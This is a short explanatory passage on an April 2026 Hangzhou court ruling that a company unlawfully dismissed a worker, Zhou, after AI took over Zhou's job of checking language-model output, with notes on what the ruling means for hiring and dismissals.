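In April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a ruling against a technology company that had dismissed a worker named Zhou, according to China's state broadcaster (CGTN, 2026). Zhou checked the output of the company's language model. When AI took over the checking, the company offered Zhou another post at 40% less pay, and dismissed Zhou for refusing. Danish workers reported checking AI output as one of their new tasks, but in this case AI soon took over that task too.

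Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to continue. The court decided that replacing Zhou with AI did not meet that test. Fortune (2026) reports the court's view that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress. The company had to pay more than 260,000 yuan, according to eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*.

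The ruling makes dismissals more expensive, which gives firms another reason to shrink by not hiring. It may protect existing workers less in a downturn, because the court noted that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty when it dismissed Zhou.
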